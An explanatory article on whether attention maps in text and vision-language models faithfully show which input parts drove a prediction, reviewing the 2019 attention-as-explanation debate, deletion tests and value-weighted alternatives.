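# Can a model's attention weights show users which parts of an input mattered?

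## What does an attention map record, and what would make it an explanation?

Attention weights are numbers inside a neural network that set how much one part of an input contributes to the processing of another. Developers often draw these weights over a photograph as a heatmap, called an attention map, and offer it to users as an explanation, on the assumption that the bright patches are the parts that mattered. Researchers have disputed that assumption since 2019, first for models that process text and later for models that also process images.

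Most of the evidence on images comes from visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task in *VQA*, with help for visually impaired people as an everyday use. Suppose a man with poor eyesight photographs his fruit bowl and types "What colour are the bananas?" to find out whether they are ripe. The model answers "yellow". A heatmap of the model's attention won't help him much, but a sighted relative who sees the bananas highlighted will probably trust the answer more. Whether that trust is justified depends on what the heatmap records.

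### How a model computes an attention weight

The systems that answer such questions today are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and generate text. Many experiments use Qwen3-VL, an open family of models from Alibaba. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts. A vision encoder turns small square patches of the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A small network called a merger compresses each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one visual token. A large language model then processes the visual tokens together with the question's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, as entering the language model's context like any other token. A piece of banana and the word "colour" are then both vectors in the same sequence.

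This limits how fine a map can be. By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), Qwen3-VL represents an 896 × 896 pixel photograph with 784 visual tokens, which form a grid of 28 × 28 cells, each 32 pixels wide. If a heatmap drawn from the language model looks smoother than this grid, the drawing software smoothed it.

The language model is a transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It processes the row of tokens in layers, and in each layer the tokens exchange information through attention. For every token the model computes a query, a key and a value, three vectors that it gets by multiplying the token's current vector by three learned matrices. To update the token at position *i*, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each position *j* it may read from. (In a model that generates text, those are the positions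 up to and including *i* itself, so the question can read from an image that precedes it.) It divides each result by the square root of *d*, the length of the query and key vectors, and then applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The result, $A_{ij}$, is the attention weight, the share of its total weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. The model multiplies each value vector by its weight, and position *i* receives the sum. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ is meant to help training. The dot product of two random vectors varies more when the vectors have more dimensions, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a range where it hardly responds to small changes, leaving little gradient for the network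 to learn from.

Suppose the photograph has only three regions. At the position where the model is about to write its answer, the scores after the division are 2 for the bananas, 1 for the bowl and 0 for the table.

| Region | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Bowl | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Table | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would produce the same weights. Because the weights must add up to 1, a region's weight can fall when nothing about that region has changed. If the table's score rises to 2, the bananas' weight drops from 0.67 to 0.42. In a real model, the text tokens also receive part of the total, so the weights on the image add up to less than 1.

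All of this describes a single head, one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer. Each head has its own learned matrices, so the model can draw on different positions for different purposes. The original transformer had eight heads per layer and stacks of six layers. Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 heads, 32 in each of 36 layers (Gandikota and Bau, 2026, *Gaze Heads*).

### From 1,152 heads to one picture

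Each of those heads produces its own map for every text position that reads from the image. If the question and answer together contain ten tokens, there are 11,520 maps for one image of a fruit bowl. The user sees only one map, so someone has to decide how to select or combine them. In *WISH*, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) call the choice of where in the model to extract the evidence a key challenge for explaining VLMs.

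*Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes one way to make an attention map. The method multiplies each attention weight in a chosen range of layers by its gradient, a measure of how strongly the output would respond to a small change in that weight, and discards the negative gradients. It then adds up the heads, takes the row for one token of the question, adds up the layers, and keeps only the part that covers the image. Finally, it normalises the numbers, reshapes them into a grid and lays the grid over the image. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) uses no gradients. It aggregates the attention of all heads and layers and draws a separate map for each token of the answer. Both methods are reasonable, but there is no reason to expect them to produce the same map.

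The layer matters because attention changes from one layer to the next. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that attention moves from the text to the image across the layers, and that deep layers focus sparsely on the regions that hold the evidence. A map from an early layer can therefore look very different from one from a late layer. *AnswerMap* (2026) compares three attention maps from the same model: one from the last layer, one from "rollout" (a method that combines the weights of successive layers), and one from the best single layer, found by trying every layer on 200 examples. The best layer differed from model to model, so no single layer can be recommended for all of them.

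Averaging attention over all heads mixes attention that depends on the question with attention that doesn't. Gandikota and Bau gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips, asked about one panel at a time, and identified 100 heads whose attention followed that panel. The heads they show for comparison, which scored low on this, spread their attention diffusely whichever panel the question named. Some image regions, known as visual attention sinks, draw a large share of attention whatever the question.

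Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, point out that averaging over heads and taking the maximum can lead to very different explanations. In the fruit bowl example, suppose a second head gives the bananas 0.05, the bowl 0.60 and the table 0.35. Averaged with the first head, the weights become 0.36, 0.42 and 0.22, and the bowl is the brightest region. If the developer instead takes the larger of the two weights for each region, they become 0.67, 0.60 and 0.35, and the bananas are brightest, although the model and its answer haven't changed.

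The choice of which text token to read attention from is easier to overlook. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention each one sends to the region a question is about, kept the top 100, and varied the procedure one choice at a time. They read the attention from the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the generated answer. Switching between these options kept a median of only 49 of the 100 heads. The top-100 lists from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads, so chance does not explain the difference.

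Reading the map from the word that names the object does not settle the matter, because another output token may put more attention on that object. In *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Lei and colleagues (2026) looked for the output token with the most attention on the target object. In their smaller model, that token was a function word such as "a" or "the" about 46% of the time. Wahba and colleagues similarly find that the map for the "a" in "a horse" already highlights the horse.

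Normalisation, the last step before the overlay, discards information that a user would want. It rescales the numbers so that the highest cell is always bright. As a result, heads that put 60% and 1% of their attention on the image can have identical heatmaps. Gandikota and Bau kept the raw weights in their own scoring because a head that puts almost no attention on the image could otherwise score perfectly.

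Some newer models have fewer attention weights to map. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the language model of Qwen3.5, in which only every fourth layer uses full attention. The others use linear attention, which needs less computation and does not produce softmax weights. In the 9B version, this leaves eight of the 32 layers with weights that can be drawn as a map.

### Three things a user may want from a map

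An attention map records how much weight the model gave each region, for some selection of heads, layers and text tokens. Whether that counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) complained that papers on attention often leave the goal unclear and don't state the intended user. They added that the implied user is typically a model developer.

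A developer looking for a fault needs a faithful explanation, one that matches what drove the model's output. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Plausibility is easy to achieve and to mistake for faithfulness. People know where they would look in the input to answer the question, so a map that highlights the same places seems right.

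Someone who has to decide when to rely on the model wants to know what it will do next time. The user's internal picture of how a system behaves is usually called a mental model. Researchers can measure it by showing people new images and questions and asking them to predict the model's answer, or whether it will be correct. A map is useful in this sense if people who have seen it predict better than people who have not. Faithfulness alone does not guarantee that. Bibal and colleagues remark that if users did not need to understand the explanation, the most faithful one would be the model itself. Bastings and Filippova allow that attention may still be a practical aid, citing a 2019 experiment by Strout and colleagues in which attention trained under human supervision helped people finish a task faster than unsupervised or random attention did.

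### The deletion test and the counterfactual image

Testing plausibility and usefulness requires experiments with people. The standard check for faithfulness is the deletion test, in which researchers remove the regions that the map marks as important, ask the question again, and compare the change in the answer with the change after removing random regions of the same size. In a typical version, *AnswerMap* takes only questions that the model got right on the intact image, divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid, paints the eight highest-valued cells grey, and counts how often the answer changes. It then does the same with eight random cells.

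The random control is the part that makes the number mean something, because any damage to an image costs some accuracy. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) has a clear example. The system in that paper answered 83.8% of the questions correctly on V\* Bench, a visual benchmark. With random regions masked, accuracy fell by 6.1 points. With the same number of regions masked according to the attention map, it fell by 47.3. The difference of about 41 points is the evidence for the map. (The map came from a special component for locating visual evidence, so the result doesn't carry over to the raw attention of an ordinary VLM.)

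One random draw is not enough, though. Kadir and Sonntag compared their chosen heads with random sets of heads, and the random sets' scores on one test ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. With a single draw, a researcher could have reached almost any conclusion about how the chosen heads compared. Random image regions pose a similar problem because some will include the bananas by chance.

A deletion test can mislead even when the control is sound. Bastings and Filippova warn that an answer may change because the damaged input is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because something important is missing. Covering part of a photograph with grey squares, for example, makes it an unusual input. Alternatives include blurring the region and inpainting, which fills the gap with generated content that matches the surroundings. Redundancy can cause the opposite error. If there are two bunches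 of bananas in the bowl and the map marks one, removing it may not change the answer, even though the model used it.

A counterfactual image is an altered or alternative image shown with the same question to see whether the model's answer changes. Covering the bananas in a picture with a grey square can establish that the region mattered. Replacing them with green bananas in the same bowl tests more specifically whether the answer depends on the region's colour, and a person can learn from the result without knowing anything about heads or layers. Someone still has to choose which part of the picture to edit, and an attention map is one possible guide.

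The fruit bowl also shows that an attention map can meet one of the three aims without meeting the others. Suppose the model has learned from its training text that bananas are yellow, and answers "yellow" to this question whatever the photograph contains, but its attention map still highlights the bananas. The map is highly plausible, but it is not faithful, because the answer is still "yellow" when the bananas are deleted. It also harms the relative, because someone who believes that the model checks the fruit will wrongly expect it to answer "green" for green bananas. A faithful explanation would highlight the word "bananas" in the question and nothing in the photograph, but most people would think that was a bug.

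A map can also meet one aim and fail another. If the model did use the photograph, but took the colour from forty scattered cells including a reflection in the bowl, a map of those cells would pass the deletion test but teach the relative almost nothing. If the map instead turned blurry whenever the model was guessing, the relative could learn to distrust blurry maps and predict errors quite well, even if the blurry regions had no part in the answer. However, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no correlation between the sharpness of a map and the correctness of the answer, although masking the most attended patches did lower accuracy.

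## What did the original dispute over attention as explanation establish?

The dispute over whether attention maps are faithful began in 2019 with text-only models far simpler than Qwen3-VL. Most of them computed one set of attention weights per text, with one weight for each word, so researchers could draw a heatmap without choosing among heads, layers and output tokens. A poor choice of heads therefore could not explain a misleading heatmap from these models.

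Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time, once forwards and once backwards, and keeps a running summary. At each word it produces a vector called a hidden state. The attention mechanism gives each hidden state a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction, such as the probability that a film review is positive. In tasks with a second text, such as a question about a news article, the weight of each word in the article also depends on the question.

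Jain and Wallace's tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about CNN articles, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (natural language inference). They reasoned that if the heatmaps were faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

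### Attention against gradients and leave-one-out scores

The comparison used two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the prediction changes in response to a small change in the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, measures how closely each one agrees with attention. Across all pairs of words in a text, τ is the share ranked in the same order by both measures minus the share ranked in opposite order. A τ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means that as many pairs agree as disagree.

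The table gives the average τ for five of the tasks. Ranges span the classes the model predicted. The last column is for a simpler model without a recurrent network, in which each word's vector depends only on that word.

| Task | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Simpler model: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
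| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Language inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In the simpler model, they agree on about 83%. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the lower agreement. When the attention mechanism scores the hidden state at "film", that vector may contain information from the whole review, but the heatmap shows the weight on the word "film" alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, illustrate this with a vector at the word "movie" that is 80% "movie" and 20% "the" and "good".

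Jain and Wallace acknowledge a weakness in these correlations. Kendall's τ counts the order of two irrelevant words as heavily as the order of two decisive ones, and a long review is mostly irrelevant words. But this noise should also have lowered the correlations in the simpler model and the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out scores. Those two scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with the BiLSTM's attention.

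### Different weights, same prediction

One review in Jain and Wallace's paper complains of "a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention heatmap highlighted "waste", which looks like an excellent explanation. Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words, which changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They repeated this for every text, with 100 shuffles each, and found many cases where a word originally had a very high weight but shuffling still made little difference to the output.

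They also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction alone. In simplified form, for original weights α and alternative weights α′, the search solves

$$\max_{\alpha'} \ \text{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)) \le \varepsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of weights are. Its maximum is about 0.69, reached when the two sets put weight on entirely different words. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the change in the prediction. With two classes, it is the change in the probability of either one. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search got close to the maximum JSD. In the film review, it found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the output was still 0.01. Jain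 and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible.

Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith independently ran an easier test. They checked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, ignoring how the network had processed the words beforehand. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. Some models applied their final attention weights to whole sentences and others to words.

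To remove an item, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, and ran the final layer again. For example, if three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first leaves weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, as one would hope. However, in the recurrent models with attention over sentences, 84% to 90% of the texts kept their classification whether the highest-weighted sentence or the random one was removed. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences.

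They therefore removed items one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, until the decision flipped. Suppose that a text has ten sentences, and that the decision flips after six removals in order of attention but after two in order of the gradient. The attention ranking has then failed to identify a small set of sentences that the decision depended on. In each of the 16 models with a network that mixes context into the word vectors, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Attention often needed fewer removals than a random order, so the weights were not meaningless, but many decisions flipped only after many items with small weights had been removed.

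Serrano and Smith also varied how far information could travel between words before the attention layer. Decisions flipped much sooner in models where each word's vector could draw only on its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still in models where no information travelled between words. In this last group, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the recurrent network.

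### "An explanation; not the explanation"

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the experiments with shuffled and substituted weights for two reasons.

One objection was that attention weights are computed by a component of the model that was trained together with the rest. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that component and searched for new ones separately for each text. They had shown that the final layer can give nearly the same output with other weights, but not that any trained model would produce those weights.

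The other argument was that an explanation can be good without being the only one. Reviews in the IMDB collection average 179 words, and the model reduces each review to one number, so many different weightings of the words will give the same result. In their view, this does not make the model's learned weighting false or meaningless.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests to find out when attention might be an explanation. The simplest was to fix all the attention weights at the same value and retrain the model. They argued that if the model does as well without learned attention, there is no point in interpreting the weights. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. On two sets of news texts, uniform weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01 (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934),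 so they dropped both sets. They also considered SST, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, borderline.

Next they measured how much attention weights vary by chance. They trained eight models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. The weights hardly changed on SST, but they varied a good deal on hospital notes from patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found on those notes less impressive.

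The third test froze a trained BiLSTM's attention weights inside a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out important words, they should improve the simpler model's predictions even without context. The table compares its performance using these weights with its performance using other weights, and with the BiLSTM's performance.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
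|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

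The simple model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The gain over uniform weights was large on diabetes (0.753 against 0.404) but only about 0.01 on SST, so SST provides little evidence either way.

The "adversary" in the last row comes from the fourth test, which was Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer to their own complaint about detached weights. They trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. Its training minimised

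$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where *a* is the adversary, *b* is the original model, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights. A larger λ rewards the adversary more for attending to different words.

Such models exist. On IMDB, with λ at 0.001, the adversary's attention was on average 0.615 away from the original's on the JSD scale, close to the maximum, and its F1 score was 0.905, about the same as the original's. On diabetes the same setting produced a similar distance, but F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is often easy to manipulate, though much less so than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested. They also pointed out that the adversary's weights were usually poor guides for the simple model. On IMDB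 they were much worse than uniform weights. (Anaemia was the exception, where the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the original's.)

### Which objections survive

The complaint about detached weights was a fair criticism of Jain and Wallace's experiment. Bibal and colleagues report that Ju and colleagues repeated the complaint in 2021, arguing that a network with substituted weights isn't a trained model. But Wiegreffe and Pinter had already trained complete models with very different attention and almost the same predictions, at least for yes-or-no classification. For those tasks, the complaint is no longer a valid defense of attention heatmaps.

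Whether the existence of other explanations matters depends on what the reader takes the heatmap to mean. Jain's answer to this point appears in the slides for his 2023 talk with Wiegreffe, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*. He agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention tells us which of them the model used. This seems the right question. In the bowl with two bunches of bananas, a map that marks only one may be incomplete rather than wrong. But a user can't tell from the map whether the marked bunch led to the prediction, whether either would have been enough, or whether neither was needed.

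The case of "waste" and "was" also has a possible explanation. In effect, the final layer in these models gives each hidden state a score and averages the scores by attention weight. Suppose the recurrent network has carried the negative sentiment of "waste" to neighbouring positions, so that the hidden states at "waste" and "was" both score −5. Moving weight from one to the other then changes nothing, because both hidden states carry the sentiment even though only "waste" expressed it. This example is hypothetical, but Bastings and Filippova cite a finding by Mohankumar and colleagues that hidden states in such models are highly similar.

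The best-supported objection is that information from different words mixes before it reaches the attention layer. Removing the recurrent network raised Jain and Wallace's correlations and made the model decisions in Serrano and Smith's tests flip sooner. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point, but their frozen-weights test suggests that the mixing is partial. The weights helped a model that sees one word at a time, which they would not have done if they were unrelated to the words they were assigned to.

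The weak correlations are now less convincing evidence against attention than they were in 2019. Neely and colleagues, whose work is covered in Bibal and colleagues' survey, compared attention with five established explanation methods and found only slight agreement among any of them. They concluded that explanations should not be judged by whether they agree with other methods. Serrano and Smith's removal test avoids this problem because it compares rankings by their effect on the model's decision. But it still changes the weights separately from the component that computed them, so the objection about detached weights partly applies to it.

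### When the model needs its attention

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that read a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* that such models are a poor test of whether attention explains predictions. When a model reads only a review, each word's score depends on that word's hidden state and on fixed parameters, so the weight acts as a gate that controls how much of the word gets through. When the model also reads a question, the weight depends on how the word relates to the question. They thought attention would be a better explanation in that case.

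Fixing the attention weights at uniform values during both training and use lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 89.9% on IMDB and from 75.7% to 33.9% on SNLI, a language inference task. English-to-German translation also became much worse.

They also showed people the three words with the highest weights and asked whether these were relevant to the prediction. For film reviews with the original weights, the raters said yes in 84% of cases. With shuffled weights, they said no in 88% of cases, but the model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly. So the original weights looked plausible to people, but the model's accuracy hardly depended on them. On bAbI, a set of simple question-answering exercises, however, shuffling reduced the share of correct answers in the sample from 98% to 24%.

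This matters here because visual question answering also has two inputs, and is closer to SNLI or bAbI than to a film review. But the large drops in accuracy are weaker evidence than they seem, because by the paper's formulas the second text reaches the final layer of these models only through the attention weights. Making the weights uniform therefore hides the second text completely. Accuracy on SNLI fell to about 34%, which is what guessing among three labels would achieve. The drop proves that the model needed its attention mechanism to take in the second text, but not that the words with high weights decided the answer. In Jain and Wallace's results, the correlation for questions on CNN articles was among the weakest.

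### Why not use a method built for the purpose?

Bastings and Filippova thought the debate had overlooked an obvious alternative. Saliency methods, also called input-attribution methods, are designed to show developers which parts of the input mattered to a prediction. Some multiply the gradient at each word by the word's vector. Others start from the output score and pass it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the words. Occlusion methods work like the leave-one-out score.

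Their main argument is that these methods typically cover the whole computation from the input to the prediction, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle, where the vectors may already mix information from different parts of the input. Convenience is also a weak reason to prefer attention, since a gradient takes one line of code and one additional backward pass through the network. They found it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, because if the gradient is the standard, researchers could show the gradient instead.

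This is hard to answer for a developer with that goal. Bibal and colleagues reply that models learn attention anyway to improve performance, so it would be useful if attention could also explain their outputs. That is a reason to hope that attention works as an explanation, but not evidence that it does. However, Bastings and Filippova do not claim that the alternatives are always right. Some saliency methods have produced unreliable results, and even a good one scores each word separately, which leaves out how the words interact.

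Bibal and colleagues surveyed the literature that followed and found that the answer varied with the task and the architecture. In most papers, researchers tested only one or two tasks of their own choosing, with different networks around the attention layer. The field also lacked an agreed way to measure faithfulness, and researchers often used gradients or similar methods as ground truth, although these can mislead too. Bibal and colleagues also report that developers can train a model to display misleading attention.

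### From one set of weights to 160,000

Jain and Wiegreffe, who were first authors on the two opposing papers, largely agreed by the time they gave a joint talk in December 2023. They agreed that both searches had found alternative attention weights, with varying success, and that attention in a recurrent network could be a faithful explanation under conditions that depended on the dataset and the model. They also agreed that the question had changed, because the models they had tested had only one layer, one query and one head. In contrast, they counted about 160,000 attention patterns (40 layers × 40 heads × 100 tokens) for a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA language model reading 100 tokens. They thought that attention was no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions, but still important for understanding how transformers work in general.

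The old experiments do not transfer easily to transformers. In the recurrent classifiers, the weighted sum went straight to the final layer, so changing the weights tested everything that attention contributed. In a transformer, each head's sum goes on to later layers together with the sums from all the other heads, so shuffling one head's weights is a different test from shuffling a whole layer's. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled whole layers in BERT, an early transformer, and performance dropped substantially even on film reviews, where shuffling had barely affected the recurrent models. The finding that attention hardly matters in single-text tasks therefore does not carry over. But disrupting a whole layer does not show whether one attention map, averaged or selected from many heads, marks the right words.

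The mixing problem probably does carry over, since tokens can exchange information at every layer of a transformer. In a VLM, the image patches pass through the vision encoder before they reach the language model. We can't tell from the text experiments how much this weakens the link between a position and its piece of the image. Those experiments also don't show how, in a network with many layers, a region can receive a high weight but hardly affect the answer, or whether deleting the regions that a VLM attends to changes its answer.

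Models that generate text also need a different measure of success. Serrano and Smith could count decision flips because their models chose among at most ten labels. They warned that this method would be too coarse for generated text, where almost any change might count as a flip. If covering part of the fruit bowl changes the answer from "yellow" to "bright yellow", the man who wanted to know whether his bananas were ripe still learns the same thing.

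## How can a region receive a high weight and have little effect on the answer?

The fruit bowl with three regions is enough to show how this can happen. The attention weights were 0.67 for the bananas, 0.24 for the bowl and 0.09 for the table. A weight only sets how much of a region's value vector gets through, and the effect on the answer also depends on that vector. Suppose the model has one layer and one head, followed by a final layer that turns the weighted sum into a score for "yellow". Each value vector then amounts to one number, the score that "yellow" would get if that region had all the weight. If those numbers are 0.1, 3 and −1, the score is

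$$0.665 \times 0.1 + 0.245 \times 3 + 0.090 \times (-1) \approx 0.71$$

The last column of the table shows the score after removing one region and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1, as Serrano and Smith did.

| Region | Weight | Value for "yellow" | Contribution | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.92 |
| Bowl | 0.24 | 3 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Table | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 | 0.88 |

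Nearly all of the score for "yellow" comes from the bowl, although the bananas have almost three times the bowl's attention weight. Deleting the bananas raises the score because most of their weight passes to the bowl. If "green" has a fixed score of 0.5, the model still answers "yellow" without the bananas but switches to "green" without the bowl.

In general, deleting region *j* changes the score *s* by

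$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(s - v_j)$$

where α is the region's weight and *v* its value. The score therefore rises whenever the region's value is below the current score, even if its contribution was positive. The method of deletion matters too. If a researcher sets the bananas' value to zero and leaves the weights alone, the score falls slightly, from 0.71 to 0.64. (Painting the bananas grey in the photograph does neither of these things exactly, because the grey patch gets a weight and a value of its own.)

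### Short vectors and irrelevant directions

A value of 0.1 can occur either because the vector is short or because it is long but points in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied the length. They wrote a head's output as a sum of weighted vectors,

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where *f(x)* is the value vector after the head's output matrix, and measured the length of each term instead of the weight alone. They ran BERT on 992 sequences of text from Wikipedia. The separator that marks the end of a passage drew a remarkably large share of attention, but its vectors were short where its weights were high. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other words. So a few special tokens have large weights that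 mostly cancel out, while an ordinary word's weight tells us almost nothing about the length of its vector. Visual attention sinks may be the image equivalent of those separators.

Taking the length of the weighted vector into account made attention somewhat more useful. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the highest weight, and then to the one with the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the second method lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%.

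Direction seems to matter more than length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the contribution of token *j* to a layer's output *o* as

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

The first factor is the attention weight, and the second is the relative length of the projected value vector. The third ranges from 1 if the vector points the same way as the output, through 0 if it is at a right angle, to −1 if it points the opposite way. The contributions from all heads and positions add up to 1, but some can be negative. In the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for 45% of the variance in contributions, excluding the first token of the text. Adding length raised this to 58%, and adding direction instead raised it to 83%. For the first token, which often receives a large share of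 attention, the weights accounted for only 8%.

They also removed tokens from four language models in order of importance. Contribution weights were better than any of the alternatives at identifying the tokens the models needed, and raw attention was the worst. This is good evidence against using attention weights alone. But a large contribution to one layer's output may have little effect on the answer, since a vector can dominate that output without favouring "yellow" over "green".

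The opposite error, a low weight with a sizeable effect, also occurs in models that process images. In *Focus Matters*, Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, caption photographs. In the middle layers of its vision encoder, they took the quarter of the patches that received the least attention and replaced their value vectors with the average for the image. A measure of how often captions mention objects that are not in the photograph fell from 45.0 to 30.8. Replacing a random quarter lowered it only to 39.6. The captions' F1 score for real objects hardly changed.

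They then amplified the contribution of the least-attended patches fivefold without changing the attention weights, and F1 fell from 74.2 to 34.7. A map of those weights would not have shown this change. However, zeroing the value vectors of the most-attended patches also damaged the captions substantially, so the weights were far from meaningless.

### Different weights, identical output

The head passes on only the weighted sum, so different weights can produce the same output. In the fruit bowl example, weights of 0, 0.43 and 0.57 also give a score of 0.71. The bananas are then completely dark on the map, but the later layers receive the same value.

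Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that if a head's value vectors have *d* dimensions and the input has more than *d* + 1 tokens, there are generally infinitely many sets of weights, all positive and adding up to 1, that leave the head's output unchanged. In BERT, *d* is 64, which puts the limit at 65 tokens, and a photograph with 784 visual tokens is well past that.

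This gives a mathematical reason why Jain and Wallace could find substitute weights, but it doesn't refute the reply that the trained model computed only one set. More practically, Brunner and colleagues subtracted the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the remainder "effective attention". This removed the peak on the separator in BERT's middle layers. Effective and raw attention are identical for inputs of up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between them falls as the input gets longer.

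### Evidence against the answer is bright too

Attention weights are never negative, so a map of them cannot show whether a region counted for or against an answer. Suppose the man asks "Are all the bananas ripe?" and the model answers "yes", although one banana is rather green. That banana may have received a high weight while making "yes" less likely. Highlighting it is not exactly wrong, since it did matter, but the relative will take it as a reason for the answer.

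Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a check for this. They take the input *x*\* with the largest weight, remove it, and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original answer ŷ:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If a token's weight is positive, removing the token should lower the model's confidence, giving a positive ΔC. If the model becomes more confident instead, the explanation has failed, which is called a faithfulness violation. To reduce the influence of any one removal method, the test averages over three: taking the token out of the input, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a blank.

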